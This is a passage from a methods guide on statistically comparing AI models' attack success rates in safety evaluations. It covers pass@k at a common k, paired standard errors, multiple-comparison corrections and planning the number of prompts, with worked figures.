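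Models can switch rank in the same way, as Llama and Qwen did after about 1,000 responses per query in the study by Angell and colleagues. If the curves cross within the range of attempts an attacker could plausibly make, neither model is safer at every number of attempts.

### Bringing unequal numbers of responses to a common k

When two models have different numbers of responses per prompt, the evaluator should compare them by pass@k instead of the any-success rate. k should be no larger than the smallest number of responses that either model gave to any prompt.

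The evaluator takes the difference between the models' estimated pass@k on each prompt and calculates the paired standard error from those differences. If one model has more responses per prompt, the evaluator can keep them all, although the model with fewer responses usually contributes more of the noise.

*V3AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, applies the pass@k estimator to four runs of each task. It reports the expected attack success rate for one, two, three and four runs sampled without replacement. Readers can therefore compare its two-run rate with the results of an evaluation that ran the same tasks only twice. The eligible tasks can differ between models, because a model must be able to do a harmless version of a task before its safety result counts. A paired comparison should use only the tasks for which both models are eligible.

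Using the same k is not enough to make two rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that both rates should also refer to a clearly defined threat model, which specifies what counts as a success, which requests the claim covers and what resources the attacker has. When an attack produces a different prompt for each model, the evaluator can still pair the results by the underlying request.

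### Testing many pairs of models

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally vulnerable models, and the chance of at least one false finding grows with the number of tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs without correcting for multiple tests produced at least one false difference in 19.2% of simulations. The figure would be 26.5% if the tests were independent, but they aren't, because each model appears in three pairs.

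The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. In the simulation it reduced the rate of false findings to 4.2%. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted p-value would be lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match.

*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) shows how correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. On 546 patient descriptions, Gemini was right and Grok wrong in 17 cases, and the reverse was true in 6. The models' separate intervals overlapped, but McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.035. This was the second smallest of four p-values, so Holm's method multiplied it by three, giving 0.104, which was no longer significant.

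For Models A and C, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.002. A Bonferroni correction for the six pairs among four models would raise it to about 0.012, which is still below 0.05, but a correction for the 36 pairs among nine models would raise it to about 0.07. A developer who planned only to compare the old and new versions doesn't need to correct for other pairs. But trying several values of k, judges or temperatures also adds tests, and an evaluator who reports only the comparison that reached significance makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

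*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends declaring the set of comparisons before looking at the p-values. A leaderboard might test only models next to each other in the ranking, which means nine tests for ten models instead of 45. The paper calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs raises the z-score needed for significance from 1.96 to 3.23 and multiplies the number of questions required by about 2.1. It also applies the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the reported differences. This method is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and may suit a first screening of many models, where one false lead does little harm.

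Intervals also need a correction if readers will use them to compare many pairs of models. For evaluations with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction. It widens each interval so that, if the comparisons were independent, all the intervals would contain their true differences in 95% of repetitions. With six comparisons, each interval has a confidence level of about 99.1%.

### Planning the number of prompts

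An evaluator can estimate how many prompts a comparison needs before running it. The first step is to choose the smallest difference that would affect a decision, δ. A common target is an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the 5% significance level. Miller's formula for the number of prompts is then:

M = 7.85 × (variance of the difference in θ + within-prompt variance of A / n_A + within-prompt variance of C / n_C) / δ²

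The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated with unrounded values, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The evaluator can estimate the variances from an earlier evaluation or a pilot with several responses per prompt.

Suppose the observed shares for Models A and C were their true probabilities. The variance of the difference in θ would be 0.0081, and the within-prompt variances would be 0.032 and 0.041. Detecting the 3-point difference would require the following numbers of prompts:

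| Responses per prompt, each model | Prompts needed, paired | Prompts needed, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 708 | 1,353 |
| 3 | 283 | 929 |
| 10 | 135 | 780 |
| 50 | 84 | 729 |

With ten responses per prompt, pairing reduces the number of prompts needed by more than four fifths. It takes no extra work, since both models need prompts anyway. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the number further, but even with unlimited responses the paired comparison would need 71 prompts.

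The original experiment used 100 prompts with ten responses each, fewer than the 135 prompts in the table. If the evaluator repeated it with 100 new prompts, the z-score would average about 2.4, and the chance of a significant result would be about two in three. The example's z-score was higher because its invented counts vary less than randomly sampled counts would. For instance, ten prompts with θ = 20% would almost never all give exactly two successes for both models.

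An evaluator without a pilot can use a rule of thumb from Wang. With one response per question, the variance of the paired difference between two models of similar ability is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the average rate. At a rate of 10%, detecting a 3-point difference would take 785 prompts by this rule, close to the 708 in the table. Wang derived the rule from tests of correctness, so a safety evaluator should replace it with measured variances once they are available.

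In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions if their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. This calculation uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference, but the stated assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, so 727 questions would be enough. Pairing therefore halves the variance in this example, rather than reducing it by a third as Miller states.

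Planning for several comparisons further increases the number of prompts needed, from 135 to about 208 with a Bonferroni correction for six pairs. If the evaluator can't get that many, the same formula can be used to calculate the smallest difference that the available prompts are likely to detect. With 100 prompts, ten responses each and a single planned comparison, the smallest difference that the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting is about 3.5 points. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the two models are equally safe, and the interval for the difference shows how large a gap could have gone undetected.
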